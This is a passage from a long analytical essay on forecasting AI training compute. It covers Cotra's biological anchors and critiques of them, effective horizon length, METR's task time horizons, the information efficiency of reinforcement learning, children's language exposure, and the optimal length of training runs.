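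10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Large brains barely change the total. Seven billion people at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each come to 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, slightly less than the worms' 10²⁵, and there were no people for nearly all of the period. The imaginary cluster would need about 800 trillion years to match the total.

Evolution also needed a world for the animals to live in, and the 10⁴¹ FLOP estimate leaves out the computation needed to simulate one. Nuño Sempere, in *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's report*, objected to people treating the number as an upper limit for this reason. Simulating a board game takes almost no computation, but simulating an ocean full of predators and prey might take more than simulating the animals' brains. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* collects estimates of this extra computation, which range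 from 10⁴⁵ FLOP, by a method based on thermodynamics, to 10⁶⁰ FLOP for simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule. It also includes an argument that evolution may have been lucky. People can only look back on a planet where evolution did produce intelligence, and the computation typically needed to succeed could be up to a million times greater.

Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, drew the opposite conclusion. He pointed out that evolution searches inefficiently, and would have given the anchor a weight of only 3%. He seems right about how much computation would probably be needed, since a developer has no reason to repeat evolution's blind search when better methods exist. Sempere's objection matters more to anyone who wants a guarantee that some amount of computation would be enough.

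Cotra used six anchors because it isn't obvious what counts as the computation that "trained" the human brain, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains. She gave most of the weight to three anchors that assume a neural network with about ten times the computing power of a brain. For these, she estimated the amount of training data from how data requirements grow with the size of present-day networks. The three differ only in effective horizon length.

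| Anchor | What it assumes | Median training compute with 2020 methods |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation up to about age 32, times about 1,000 | 10²⁷ FLOP (10²⁸ after ruling out low values) |
| Neural network, short horizon | Useful feedback after about half a minute | 10³¹ FLOP |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with feedback after years | 3 × 10³³ FLOP |
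| Neural network, medium horizon | Useful feedback after about nine hours | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP |
| Neural network, long horizon | Useful feedback after about a year | 10³⁸ FLOP |
| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems | 10⁴¹ FLOP |

She also left about a 10% chance that even the evolution anchor was too low.

The plain lifetime figure and the evolution figure differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, although both describe how the same adult brain came about. Nearly all of the difference is computation used to find a good learner rather than to teach one. People who say AGI will take little computation usually assume that someone will find the learning algorithm by thinking. Cotra's larger numbers apply if developers have to make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

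### Does the factor of a thousand count the same inefficiency twice?

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI modelled on the brain might work, disagreed with Cotra's 5% in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021). He considered the possibility that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm very different from today's deep neural networks, one that people could understand but haven't yet worked out. He didn't claim to believe exactly this, but if it is true, Cotra's argument from what companies had failed to build is no longer persuasive, since no company can use an undiscovered algorithm.

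Byrnes also thought that Cotra's factor of 1,000 counted the inefficiency of human inventions twice, and he used electricity as an analogy. Suppose that simulating a brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and that a computer performs 5 × 10⁹ FLOP per joule. The computer then draws 200 kilowatts, ten thousand times as much as the brain's 20 watts. Human inventions are generally less efficient than natural ones, but it would make no sense to multiply the 200 kilowatts by another 1,000 for that reason, because the calculation already includes the computer's inefficiency. Similarly, Carlsmith had already translated the brain's work into computer operations before Cotra applied her factor.

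Byrnes expected the right factor to be well below one. A laptop can multiply two numbers in nanoseconds, but it would take far longer to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. Likewise, if thirty neurons were wired in a loop to produce a steady rhythm, a programmer could replace them with one line of code that calculates a sine wave. Anyone who understood the brain's algorithm could write it directly for a computer, without simulating the neurons. Byrnes therefore concluded that training could plausibly cost less than $10 million.

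Byrnes is right that the analogy with manufacturing involves double counting, but Cotra's point about data does not. Carlsmith's conversion covers the computation needed to do one second of the brain's work. It doesn't cover the extra seconds that a worse learner needs, and GPT-3 had needed about a hundred lifetimes of them. Byrnes avoids this problem by assuming an algorithm that learns from as little data as the brain does. So he and Cotra mostly disagree about which algorithm developers will use. A large factor is reasonable for present-day networks, but there is no good reason to add one for a brain-like algorithm.

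### How real training runs compare

When Cotra wrote, the largest training runs were still below the plain lifetime anchor of 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and its estimate for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, is about 5 × 10²⁶. Grok 4 is therefore at 500 times the plain anchor and half of Cotra's adjusted median of 10²⁷. The comparison depends heavily on the assumed speed of the brain:

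| Assumed speed of the brain | Computation in 10⁹ seconds | GPT-4, in upbringings | Grok 4, in upbringings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 10²² FLOP | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10²⁴ FLOP | 20 | 500 |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.2 | 5 |
| 10²¹ FLOP/s | 10³⁰ FLOP | 0.00002 | 0.0005 |

Training Grok 4 took more computation than a human upbringing does at any value in Carlsmith's main range. Even if the estimate for Grok 4 were 31 times too high, which is the margin Epoch AI gives its most speculative figures, the model would still be above the plain anchor. With the same error, GPT-4 might not be. Later models may have used considerably more computation than Grok 4, but developers of closed models rarely publish the figures needed to check.

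Putting Grok 4's training run at half the adjusted median also understates it in one sense, because Cotra's figures assume the methods of 2020. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander's February 2026 review of her forecast, reports data from Epoch AI that put algorithmic progress at about a factor of three per year. Five years of that would make the run worth about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP of effective compute on a 2020 base, above even the higher median of 10²⁸. At the roughly 30% a year that Cotra had expected, it would be worth only about 2 × 10²⁷.

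So developers have probably passed the lifetime anchor with its factor of 1,000 included, and the world economy is not growing at 30% a year. This is evidence against the adjusted anchor but doesn't refute it, because Cotra put half of the probability above the median, with a long tail, and a sufficiently capable system might take a few years to raise economic growth.

If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is about right, then once a model's training passes the plain anchor, a shortage of raw computation no longer explains why the model can't do something that a thirty-year-old can. The explanation must lie in the algorithm, the data, or some resource that FLOP don't measure, such as memory. A model trained with 500 upbringings' worth of computation hasn't necessarily learned as much as even one adult, because the number of operations doesn't determine what they achieve. Today's methods may still need more computation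 to reach AGI. But if someone found an algorithm as efficient as the brain's, existing clusters could supply it with hundreds of upbringings' worth of computation. That possibility weakens the case that the cost of training will keep the transition slow.

### Can biology constrain the cost at all?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, rejected the whole approach. He didn't trust the anchors, and he expected some new method to make the calculations irrelevant before the forecast date. Alexander covered the dispute at length in *Biological Anchors: A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work* (2022).

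Cotra treated progress in algorithms mainly as a steady reduction in the computation required, but an example quoted in Alexander's review shows that more computation can't always make up for missing knowledge. If ten years of progress halves the computation required three or four times, a team with the knowledge of 2006 should have been able to match AlphaGo by using 8 to 16 times as much computing power. No team could have done that, because in 2006 researchers were only starting to publish ways of getting deep networks to train properly.

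Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of Cotra's method, but defended it in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. A bound can be useful if it identifies an amount of computation that would probably be enough, even if the real requirement turns out to be far lower. This is a fair defence against the complaint that the anchors are imprecise, but a weaker one against the AlphaGo example, in which there was enough computation but it would have been useless without the right software. Carlsmith attached the same condition to his own estimate that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough.

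Progress since then has been closer to the steady course Cotra described than Yudkowsky expected. Alexander sees no change of method so far large enough to disrupt it, and he credits Cotra with foreseeing that more computation would drive improvement. But he now thinks her median date, in the 2050s, is much too late. He attributes the error mainly to her estimate of algorithmic progress, which she had said was the part of the model she had studied least and which she based mostly on one paper about image recognition.

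Alexander took his numbers from John Crox's 2025 report card on a later version of the model, which Tom Davidson built to include AI's contribution to its own improvement. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6 times a year, but it grew about 10.7 times. Over five years, that difference would make effective compute about 230 times larger than expected. When Crox put the newer growth rates into Davidson's model, the model's predicted date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

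*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that Yudkowsky was right about the method. It says that the hard part was always estimating how much computation AGI requires, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. For the scenario *AI 2027*, for example, Daniel Kokotajlo kept much of her framework but replaced the anchors with his own estimates.

The reply is right that Crox's correction doesn't settle the hard part, which is how much computation AGI needs in total. Growth in computing power and efficiency can be checked against records, but nobody can check the total until someone builds AGI. The revised date of 2030 still depends on an assumed total, and the model's success in estimating growth is little evidence that this total is right. For the same reason, it is premature to call the anchors "seriously wrong", except for the lowest one, which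 developers have had a chance to test.

Faster algorithmic progress also means that Cotra's larger numbers should not be treated as fixed, as they often are. Her short-horizon median was 10³¹ FLOP with 2020 methods. If methods for the whole task had improved threefold each year since then, the same result would take about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2026, about 27 times the estimate for Grok 4. Progress on the whole task may have been slower, since researchers measure algorithmic progress on tasks that existing models can already do.

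## How much experience does a learning system need?

Cotra's larger anchors are far above the computation in a human upbringing mainly because she expected a machine to need much more experience than a person does. Cotra estimated training compute by multiplying three quantities:

training compute = *F* × *H* × *S*

*F* is the computation the model does in each subjective second, *H* is its effective horizon length in subjective seconds, and *S* is the number of samples, or useful pieces of feedback, it needs. Larger models need more samples. Cotra estimated that *S* = 1,700 × *P*⁰·⁸ for a model with *P* parameters.

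Suppose a model does 10¹⁵ FLOP per subjective second, which is Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, and needs 10¹² samples. The total then depends on how long it waits for each sample:

| Effective horizon length | Training compute | Total experience | Multiple of Grok 4's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One second | 10²⁷ FLOP | 32,000 years | 2 |
| One hour | 3.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 114 million years | 7,200 |
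| One year | about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 1 trillion years | about 60 million |

Uncertainty about the horizon can matter more than uncertainty about the brain's speed. Carlsmith's main range for the brain's speed covers a factor of 10,000. If parameters grow in step with speed, the number of samples grows too, and going from the bottom of the range to the top multiplies training compute by about 16 million. Cotra considered horizons from one second to 32 years, a factor of a billion, and called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

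Her report, as quoted in the AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, defines the horizon as the amount of data a model must process before it is clear whether a small change to the model improved or worsened its performance. This is broader than the length of a task, because noisy scores and rare but important situations lengthen the horizon, as do slow consequences. Good advice from an expert can shorten it, because the learner doesn't have to wait for a project to fail.

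### The case for year-long feedback

Cotra took the long horizons seriously because ordinary training is a slow way to learn. A professional *StarCraft* player practises for a few years, but AlphaStar needed 400,000 subjective years of play. OpenAI Five, which plays the video game *Dota 2*, needed 7,000. An AI that could replace almost any worker, or do the hardest parts of research, would have to learn about problems its training had not covered roughly as efficiently as a person does.

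Cotra doubted that researchers could write a learning rule that efficient by hand. She expected them to use meta-learning, in which ordinary training searches for a model that has its own, better way of learning. The training program has to let each candidate model try to learn something and then measure how well it did. Evolution similarly selected animals by how they fared over a whole life, and their generations lasted months or years. She therefore took months or years as a naive first guess for the horizon.

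Cotra worked through a smaller example, a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed one hour of play per sample and a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 3 × 10⁹ parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. Her formula gives about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ samples and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have cost about $200 million in 2020. She thought this might explain why nobody had built such a model. However, its absence is equally consistent with meta-learning not working however much is spent.

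The analogy with evolution also has a weakness. Natural selection acted on brains only through whether animals survived and bred, but engineers can score a system's intermediate work without waiting for the final result.

### How short lessons might be enough

Cotra listed several ways to avoid year-long feedback loops. A model can imitate experts, or people can reward behaviour they expect to be useful later, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing its teeth. A model can also learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together. *Fermi estimate of future training runs*, written in 2021, relies on a similar assumption, that copying what the brain does in one second would capture a whole step of thought. Some skills may also carry over to longer tasks, since a model that has really learned the rules of addition can add longer numbers than it practised on.

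Long skills may also be simple. In one of Cotra's examples, a simulated body must learn to control many muscles, with feedback at every step, and must also learn to keep moving left, which pays off only after 10,000 steps. If the first skill takes *N* parameters and the second takes *M*, the average horizon might be:

(*N* × 1 + *M* × 10,000) ÷ (*N* + *M*)

With a million parameters for movement and ten for direction, the average is 1.1 steps. OpenAI Five may be a real example. A game of *Dota 2* lasts about twenty minutes, but the program beat strong players while using a horizon of about two minutes, largely because its fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

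A small share of long samples can still account for most of the training cost. If 1% of the samples must take a year each, the average horizon is at least 3.65 days, however short the other 99% are. Cotra also modelled a gradual decline, in which a fraction *q* of the samples goes to one-second skills, the same fraction of the rest goes to ten-second skills, and so on up to about 32 years. The average is 15 minutes if *q* is 0.8 and 4.4 years if *q* is 0.2. Nobody knows the right value, or whether real skills follow this pattern. Cotra gave 20% of the weight in her forecast to short horizons, 30% to medium ones and 15% to long ones.

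*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) tested the effect of the horizon in a toy problem. At each step a network saw a random handwritten digit and had to identify it. The researchers varied the number of later rewards that the training algorithm credited to each answer. Because the digits were independent, those later rewards had nothing to do with the answer and only added noise. The theory predicts that the noise in each update, measured by its variance, is approximately:

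*A* + *B* × (*h* + 1/*h* − 2)

Here *h* is the horizon in steps, *A* is the noise inherent in the task, and *B* measures the noise from crediting the wrong actions. The second part is zero when *h* is 1 and grows in proportion to *h* when *h* is large. A learner can cancel extra noise by averaging over more samples, so the number of samples needed should be a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon. The number of attempts needed for 99% accuracy followed this pattern closely, except at very short horizons and in larger models.

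So doubling the horizon less than doubles the training required while the fixed part is large, but nearly doubles it once the horizon is long. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws*, a forum discussion of the paper, notes that this implies less training than if the requirement were proportional to the horizon. It adds that the experiment ignored sparse rewards, which would increase the training required. The network also never had to explore or plan, so the experiment can't show how many samples a year-long project would require.

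### Do models that practise short tasks manage long ones?

Language models get most of their training from feedback on single tokens, so their performance on longer work gives some evidence about whether short lessons carry over to long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures this performance with tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several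 times faster than people.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 a horizon of about 110 minutes and found that the longest horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used more tasks, estimated that they had doubled every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. It warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, too few to distinguish a 20-hour horizon from a 60-hour one.

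A working year is about 2,000 hours, or seven doublings beyond 16 hours. Those doublings would take about four years if horizons double every seven months, or less than two if they double every 89 days. Both estimates extrapolate the trend far past the tasks anyone has measured.

The existing measurements are uncertain too. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for errors in the human completion times might reduce the horizons of leading models by about 30%, though anything from no reduction to 60% is possible. *How to game the METR plot* objects that METR had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered in 2025, and that a company could train on similar material because the topics are public. A reply to the post cites six years of earlier data and similar trends in other collections of tasks. This is good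 evidence for the general growth in horizons, but it does little to support any single model's score.

Horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR (2026) reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks, partly because the models interpret images poorly. Even in software, METR compares the models with people new to a project and gives both a clear goal that a computer can check. Someone with years of experience at a company would do much of this work faster, and few jobs have automatic scoring.

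METR's time horizon measures the length of tasks that AI can do, based on how long they take people. Cotra's effective horizon length concerns how often a model needs feedback during training, so her short-horizon anchor allows a system to do long tasks by using skills it learned from quick feedback. Alexander confuses the two measures in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, arguing that the anchor based on a horizon of seconds must be wrong because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds. If anything, the growth in METR's horizons makes it more plausible that skills learned from quick feedback are enough for long tasks.

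But developers have also been training models on longer tasks, and METR suggested that this kind of reinforcement learning could explain the faster growth since 2024. The growth is therefore uncertain evidence that short lessons are enough, because the measurements don't distinguish between skills that carried over and skills that the models practised directly.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, expects each further increase in task length to require fewer new skills. A founder builds a company over twenty years by programming, raising money, hiring people and learning to combine such stages, not by using a separate twenty-year skill. The group therefore thinks that going from one-second tasks to one-day tasks requires more new skills than going from one year to 100,000 years. If so, a system that can manage month-long projects might soon manage much longer ones,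 which would make the last stage of progress toward AGI faster than METR's trend.

Alexander also doubts that AGI needs a horizon of years, because people can split most projects into parts, and many employees leave before a long project ends. He reports the group's guess that AI would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months before it could seriously speed up its own development. The argument is reasonable for work that people can hand over with good notes, but less convincing for judgement about which project to start, because the person who made a bad choice may be the only one who remembers the reasons for it.

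### Learning from one bit at a time

Turing's point that a pupil can't learn more from rewards than the rewards contain applies to reinforcement learning. Toby Ord quantified it in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). Identifying one token out of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits. A partly trained language model can already guess much of what comes next, so Ord estimated that each token gives it about 3 new bits for most of pretraining.

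In a task that a model either passes or fails, all the feedback comes at the end. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, the result contains on average:

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*) bits

This peaks at one bit when *p* is 50%. At 99% it is only 0.08 bits, because the result is almost certain in advance. A model that writes 10,000 tokens before it gets its result therefore learns at most 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guessed that the hardest tasks OpenAI's o3 could do half the time took about a million tokens, which would give at most a millionth of a bit per token. Pretraining offers about three million times as much information per token processed.

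These long attempts also correspond to long horizons in Cotra's sense. She converted GPT-3's training text into reading time at about three tokens a second, and at that speed a million tokens take nearly four days. If each attempt of that length gives one useful piece of feedback, the training is already in her medium range, which runs from 17 minutes to about a week and a half.

Ord noted that the calculation sets only an upper limit on what a model could learn. A grader can award partial marks, and knowing whether a program works may be worth more than knowing the exact wording of a careless forum comment. He guessed that reinforcement learning would give models great depth in the subjects developers chose to train on, but less of the unexpected breadth that came from pretraining. That would matter for AGI, which is broad by definition.

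In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used benchmark data from OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate how much they improve with more reinforcement learning. He found that it typically takes 10,000 times as much computation in reinforcement learning to match the gain from using 100 times as much computation when the model answers. The shortage of information can't explain this result alone. If reinforcement learning were always a million times less informative, it would start from a worse position but could still improve at the same rate with each tenfold increase in computation. For the rate to fall, the disadvantage would have to grow as training continues, which may happen if developers keep moving to longer tasks.

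Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, estimated how much practice general reinforcement learning would take. They began with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes per problem, a person would need about six years. This training used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. With the same computation per problem, scaling up to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, comparable with the pretraining of leading models, would take a thousand times as many problems, or about 6,000 years of human work. They rounded this to 10,000 years, which they say is roughly how much work it took to make *Grand Theft Auto V* or Windows Server 2008.

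The three wrote this for their startup, Mechanize, which develops simulated workplaces and training data for AI and stands to gain if developers decide they need thousands of years' worth of new tasks. Their arithmetic is easy to follow, but it assumes that the computation per problem stays constant. A model that is larger, reasons for longer or attempts each problem more times uses the same computation on fewer problems. They acknowledge that it is unclear what developers will do in practice. The estimate is also for matching a pretraining budget, and Barnett and colleagues doubted that even training on that scale would automate all work.

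If 100,000 copies of a system practiced in parallel at human speed, they would accumulate ten thousand years of experience in about five weeks. Supplying varied tasks that a computer can score is harder. Barnett and colleagues proposed having models rebuild existing software, so that a program could check whether the new version behaves exactly like the original. This would provide plenty of long programming tasks, but it has no obvious equivalent for managing people or choosing a research question.

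DeepSeek-R1 also provides a rough check on the rows for longer samples in the table at the start of this section. A trillion hour-long samples would take 114 million years of experience. Even if R1 attempted every problem a hundred times, it would have had only about 600 years of practice. The comparison is loose, because R1 is smaller than the model in the table and its problems were short. Still, it suggests that pretraining gives a model most of the skills it needs for checkable tasks, and that a relatively small amount of slower feedback can then organise them.

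Developers have had less success forecasting the returns from reinforcement learning than from pretraining. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) report progress in two game environments, where they used small training runs to predict the performance of runs with up to a hundred times as much computation, and the best way to divide that computation. Comparable laws for office work or research would let a developer estimate how much experience a system needs before paying for it, but most of that work lacks the cheap practice and clear score that games provide.

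### A child's words and a model's tokens

*Mapping the Early Language Environment Using All-Day Recordings and Automated Analysis* (Gilkerson et al., 2017) used wearable recorders and software to count the words adults spoke near children aged two months to four years. The average over more than 3,000 recordings was about 12,000 words in a twelve-hour day, or about 4.5 million a year. At that rate, a twenty-year-old would have heard about 90 million words, not counting reading or anything the recorders missed.

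GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, or about 225 billion words if a token is three-quarters of a word. That is 2,500 times what the twenty-year-old has heard. For the openly released model with 15.5 trillion training tokens, the ratio is about 130,000. Cotra's figure for GPT-3's training text is smaller, about a hundred lifetimes, because she assumed a person who reads nonstop, without sleeping.

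Some of this difference arises because the models learn many more subjects than a person does. No twenty-year-old knows tax law, organic chemistry and dozens of programming languages. Researchers can compare learning efficiency more fairly by giving a model about as much language as a child gets and testing it on things that children learn.

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition in which teams trained language models on 100 million words, roughly what a child has encountered by early adolescence, or on only 10 million. The text included transcribed speech, film subtitles and children's books. The organisers tested whether the models assigned higher probability to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones, and how well they adapted to language-understanding tasks. On these tests, the best entry outperformed models trained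 on trillions of words.

This result undermines the claim that a neural network always needs thousands of childhoods of text to learn grammar. But nobody showed that the models could hold an intelligent conversation or learn a job, as an adolescent can, and the tests covered little of the knowledge that makes a large model useful. In their report on the second challenge, Hu, Mueller and colleagues (2024) found a strong positive relationship between the entries' training compute and their scores, although the limits on words had not changed.

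Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, trained a network on recordings of what one child saw and heard. The child wore a head-mounted camera at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months, which produced 61 hours of video with transcribed speech, around 1% of the child's waking life in that period. The network learned to match what people said with what the camera recorded at the time. When given a word and four pictures, it chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

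The network had no built-in rules for language, so the study shows that a fairly general learner can learn to connect some words with objects from a small part of one child's experience. But it tested only a few common nouns, and people had already transcribed the speech.

### Why do people need less?

One explanation is innate structure, the useful expectations that Cotra thought babies might be born with. The human genome limits how detailed this structure can be. It holds about 750 megabytes, while Ord's estimate of GPT-4's parameters comes to about 3.75 trillion bytes, some 5,000 times as much. The genome can't contain anything like a trained network of that size, but it has ample room for a good learning rule and some helpful starting assumptions. The mouse genome is about as large as ours, so genome size explains little about why people are better learners.

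Comparisons in video games show how much prior knowledge can matter. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* reports that a person can learn the simple shooting game *StarPilot* in a few rounds, while even a hypothetical network of unlimited width would need 18 million interactions, about 10,000 times as many. The paper points out that the person can already see, but the network must learn to recognise shapes from scratch. For *Dota 2*, where the program received organised information instead of raw images, the estimated gap was smaller, at 100 to 1,000 times. That comparison is fairer, but the human player still has a lifetime of useful intuitions.

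Children also see, touch and act on the things they hear about, so a word count leaves out most of their experience. This experience probably helps them learn what many words mean, but it is unlikely to account for the whole difference. Children who are born blind learn to speak fluently without hearing thousands of times as many words as sighted children. The second BabyLM challenge had a track for models trained on images as well as text, and no entry in it beat the organisers' baselines. This may be because the methods for combining images and text were poor, or because the images had little in common with a child's surroundings.

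The brain may also have a better learning algorithm. People can reason about a surprising event and decide how to revise their beliefs, whereas ordinary training makes the same kind of numerical adjustment for every example. Cotra gave this as a reason to expect meta-learning. The explanation fits the facts, but it's hard to test until someone identifies the algorithm, and innate structure could produce many of the same results.

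The last explanation is size. Larger models learn more from each token, and a brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, perhaps a hundred to a thousand times as many connections as GPT-4 has parameters. A brain also has only one lifetime to gather data, whereas developers have had plenty of text and have tried to save computation. It therefore made sense for developers to train smaller models on more data, and part of the gap may come from this choice.

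The scaling law that *Fermi estimate of future training runs* takes from Kaplan and colleagues allows a check. In this law, the prediction error depends on the sum of two terms, one that shrinks as the model grows and one that shrinks as the data grows:

error = [(*a* ÷ parameters)ʳ + *b* ÷ tokens]ᶜ

The constants *a*, *b*, *c* and *r* depend on the task, and the estimate uses values of *r* between 0.5 and 1. When a developer divides a fixed amount of computation optimally, the second term is *r* times the first. Making the model infinitely large removes the first term, so the second can grow to replace it and the model reaches the same error with less data. The saving is only a factor of two if *r* is 1, or three if *r* is 0.5. The *StarPilot* experiments gave a similar result. A network of unlimited width would need about half as many interactions as the largest one the researchers trained.

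So size alone can't explain a gap of a factor of thousands, at least with present training methods. Size might help more when combined with methods designed for scarce data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how well a developer could do with only 200 million tokens and unlimited computation. They trained models on the same text repeatedly, applied much stronger penalties against memorising it, and combined the predictions of several models. Extrapolating from their results, they estimated that the best recipe would match a standard one with about five times as much data.

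A factor of five closes little of the gap with people, but the experiment shows that developers can make up for less data with more computation. This would help most where experience takes a long time to gather. A learner that needs a hundred month-long research projects could get them from a single company in a month by working on all of them at once. A learner that needs a hundred thousand would have trouble finding enough, however many chips it had.

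## How long does a training run last, and why not longer?

When a model learns from data that already exists, such as text, its developer can partly choose how long to train it. A three-year run would use twelve times as much computation as a three-month run on the same cluster. Developers don't train one model for that long, and the simplest explanation is that chips and training methods improve so fast that a three-year run would be out of date before it ended.

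### The best length for a fixed deadline

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this explanation into a formula. Suppose a developer has a fixed sum to spend on chips and needs a finished model by date *T*. If it buys the chips and starts training at date *S*, it gets:

computation per dollar = *H*(*S*) × (*T* − *S*)

*H*(*S*) is the computing speed that a dollar buys at the start, and *T* − *S* is the length of the run. Chips improve at a steady rate *g*, so waiting one more day raises *H* by a fraction *g* × (one day). Waiting also takes a day off the run, which is a fraction (one day) ÷ (*T* − *S*) of its length. In a ten-year run that loss is small and waiting pays. In a run of a few weeks the loss outweighs the gain, and the developer should have started earlier. The two are equal when:

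*T* − *S* = 1 ÷ *g*

The best length therefore depends only on *g*, the rate of improvement, not on the deadline or the size of the budget or model. In 2022, performance per dollar was doubling about every two and a half years, which makes *g* 0.281 and the best length 3.55 years. Waiting also brings better algorithms and larger budgets, so their growth rates add to *g* and shorten the best length.

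| What improves while the developer waits | Combined growth rate per year | Best length |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.28 | 3.55 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 0.82 | 1.22 years |
| Chips and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

Sevilla and colleagues originally gave 2.5 months for the last case, but corrected an arithmetic error in 2023. They were least sure about algorithmic progress, because they took its growth rate from image recognition, where efficiency had improved 44-fold in seven years.

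Epoch AI has since updated the inputs. It estimates that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year and chips by a factor of 1.35 for the same money. Natural logarithms convert these into continuous growth rates:

1 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 1 ÷ (1.099 + 0.300) = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months

Epoch AI's range for this limit is 6.1 to 14.2 months. The range leaves out the effect of rising budgets because Epoch AI thinks developers can now add newly bought chips to a run in progress, so they don't have to wait for next year's budget before they start.

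This is only partly right. In Sevilla and colleagues' equations, the growth in budgets cancels out when a developer can add chips, but only if algorithms don't improve. If they do, the added chips still have to use the training method chosen at the start, so a developer that expects much more money next year has a reason to wait and spend it on a better method. Epoch AI added this case to the 2022 report in May 2026. With the old growth rates, the best length is 10.2 months, compared with 14.6 months for a fixed budget. With the new rates for chips and algorithms and the old rate for budgets, the same equation gives about 6.6 months. So 8.6 months may be slightly too long, though 6.6 is still within Epoch AI's range.

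The growth rates may have changed in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines figures that OpenAI published for 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5. They show each model's log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, on code from OpenAI's own codebase. This error fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. If algorithms were now improving tenfold a year, the best run would last only 4.6 months. But the error also falls when a developer uses more computation, so the acceleration doesn't directly measure how fast algorithms are improving.

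Missing the best length costs less than one might expect. A run of length *L* gets this share of the effective compute that the best run would have got for the same money:

share of maximum = *gL* × e^(1 − *gL*)

With Epoch AI's inputs, a three-month run gets 67% of the maximum and a three-year run gets 17%. A developer therefore has a strong reason to avoid runs of several years, but only a weak reason to extend a three-month run to nine months.

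### How long runs have lasted

Epoch AI also found that run length grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year across 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by compute at the time. If that growth continued, runs would reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. In *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, Epoch AI expects runs of a full year around 2029, with a range from 2026 to 2036, and considers anything longer unlikely under current conditions.

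A separate list from Epoch AI gives the lengths of individual runs up to July 2025. Dividing each run's compute by its length in days gives its average speed.

| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Days | FLOP per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 15 | 2.1 × 10²² |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 64 | 3.9 × 10²² |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 | 2.2 × 10²³ |
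| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 180 | 2.1 × 10²² |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 | 4.3 × 10²³ |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 | 3.9 × 10²⁴ |
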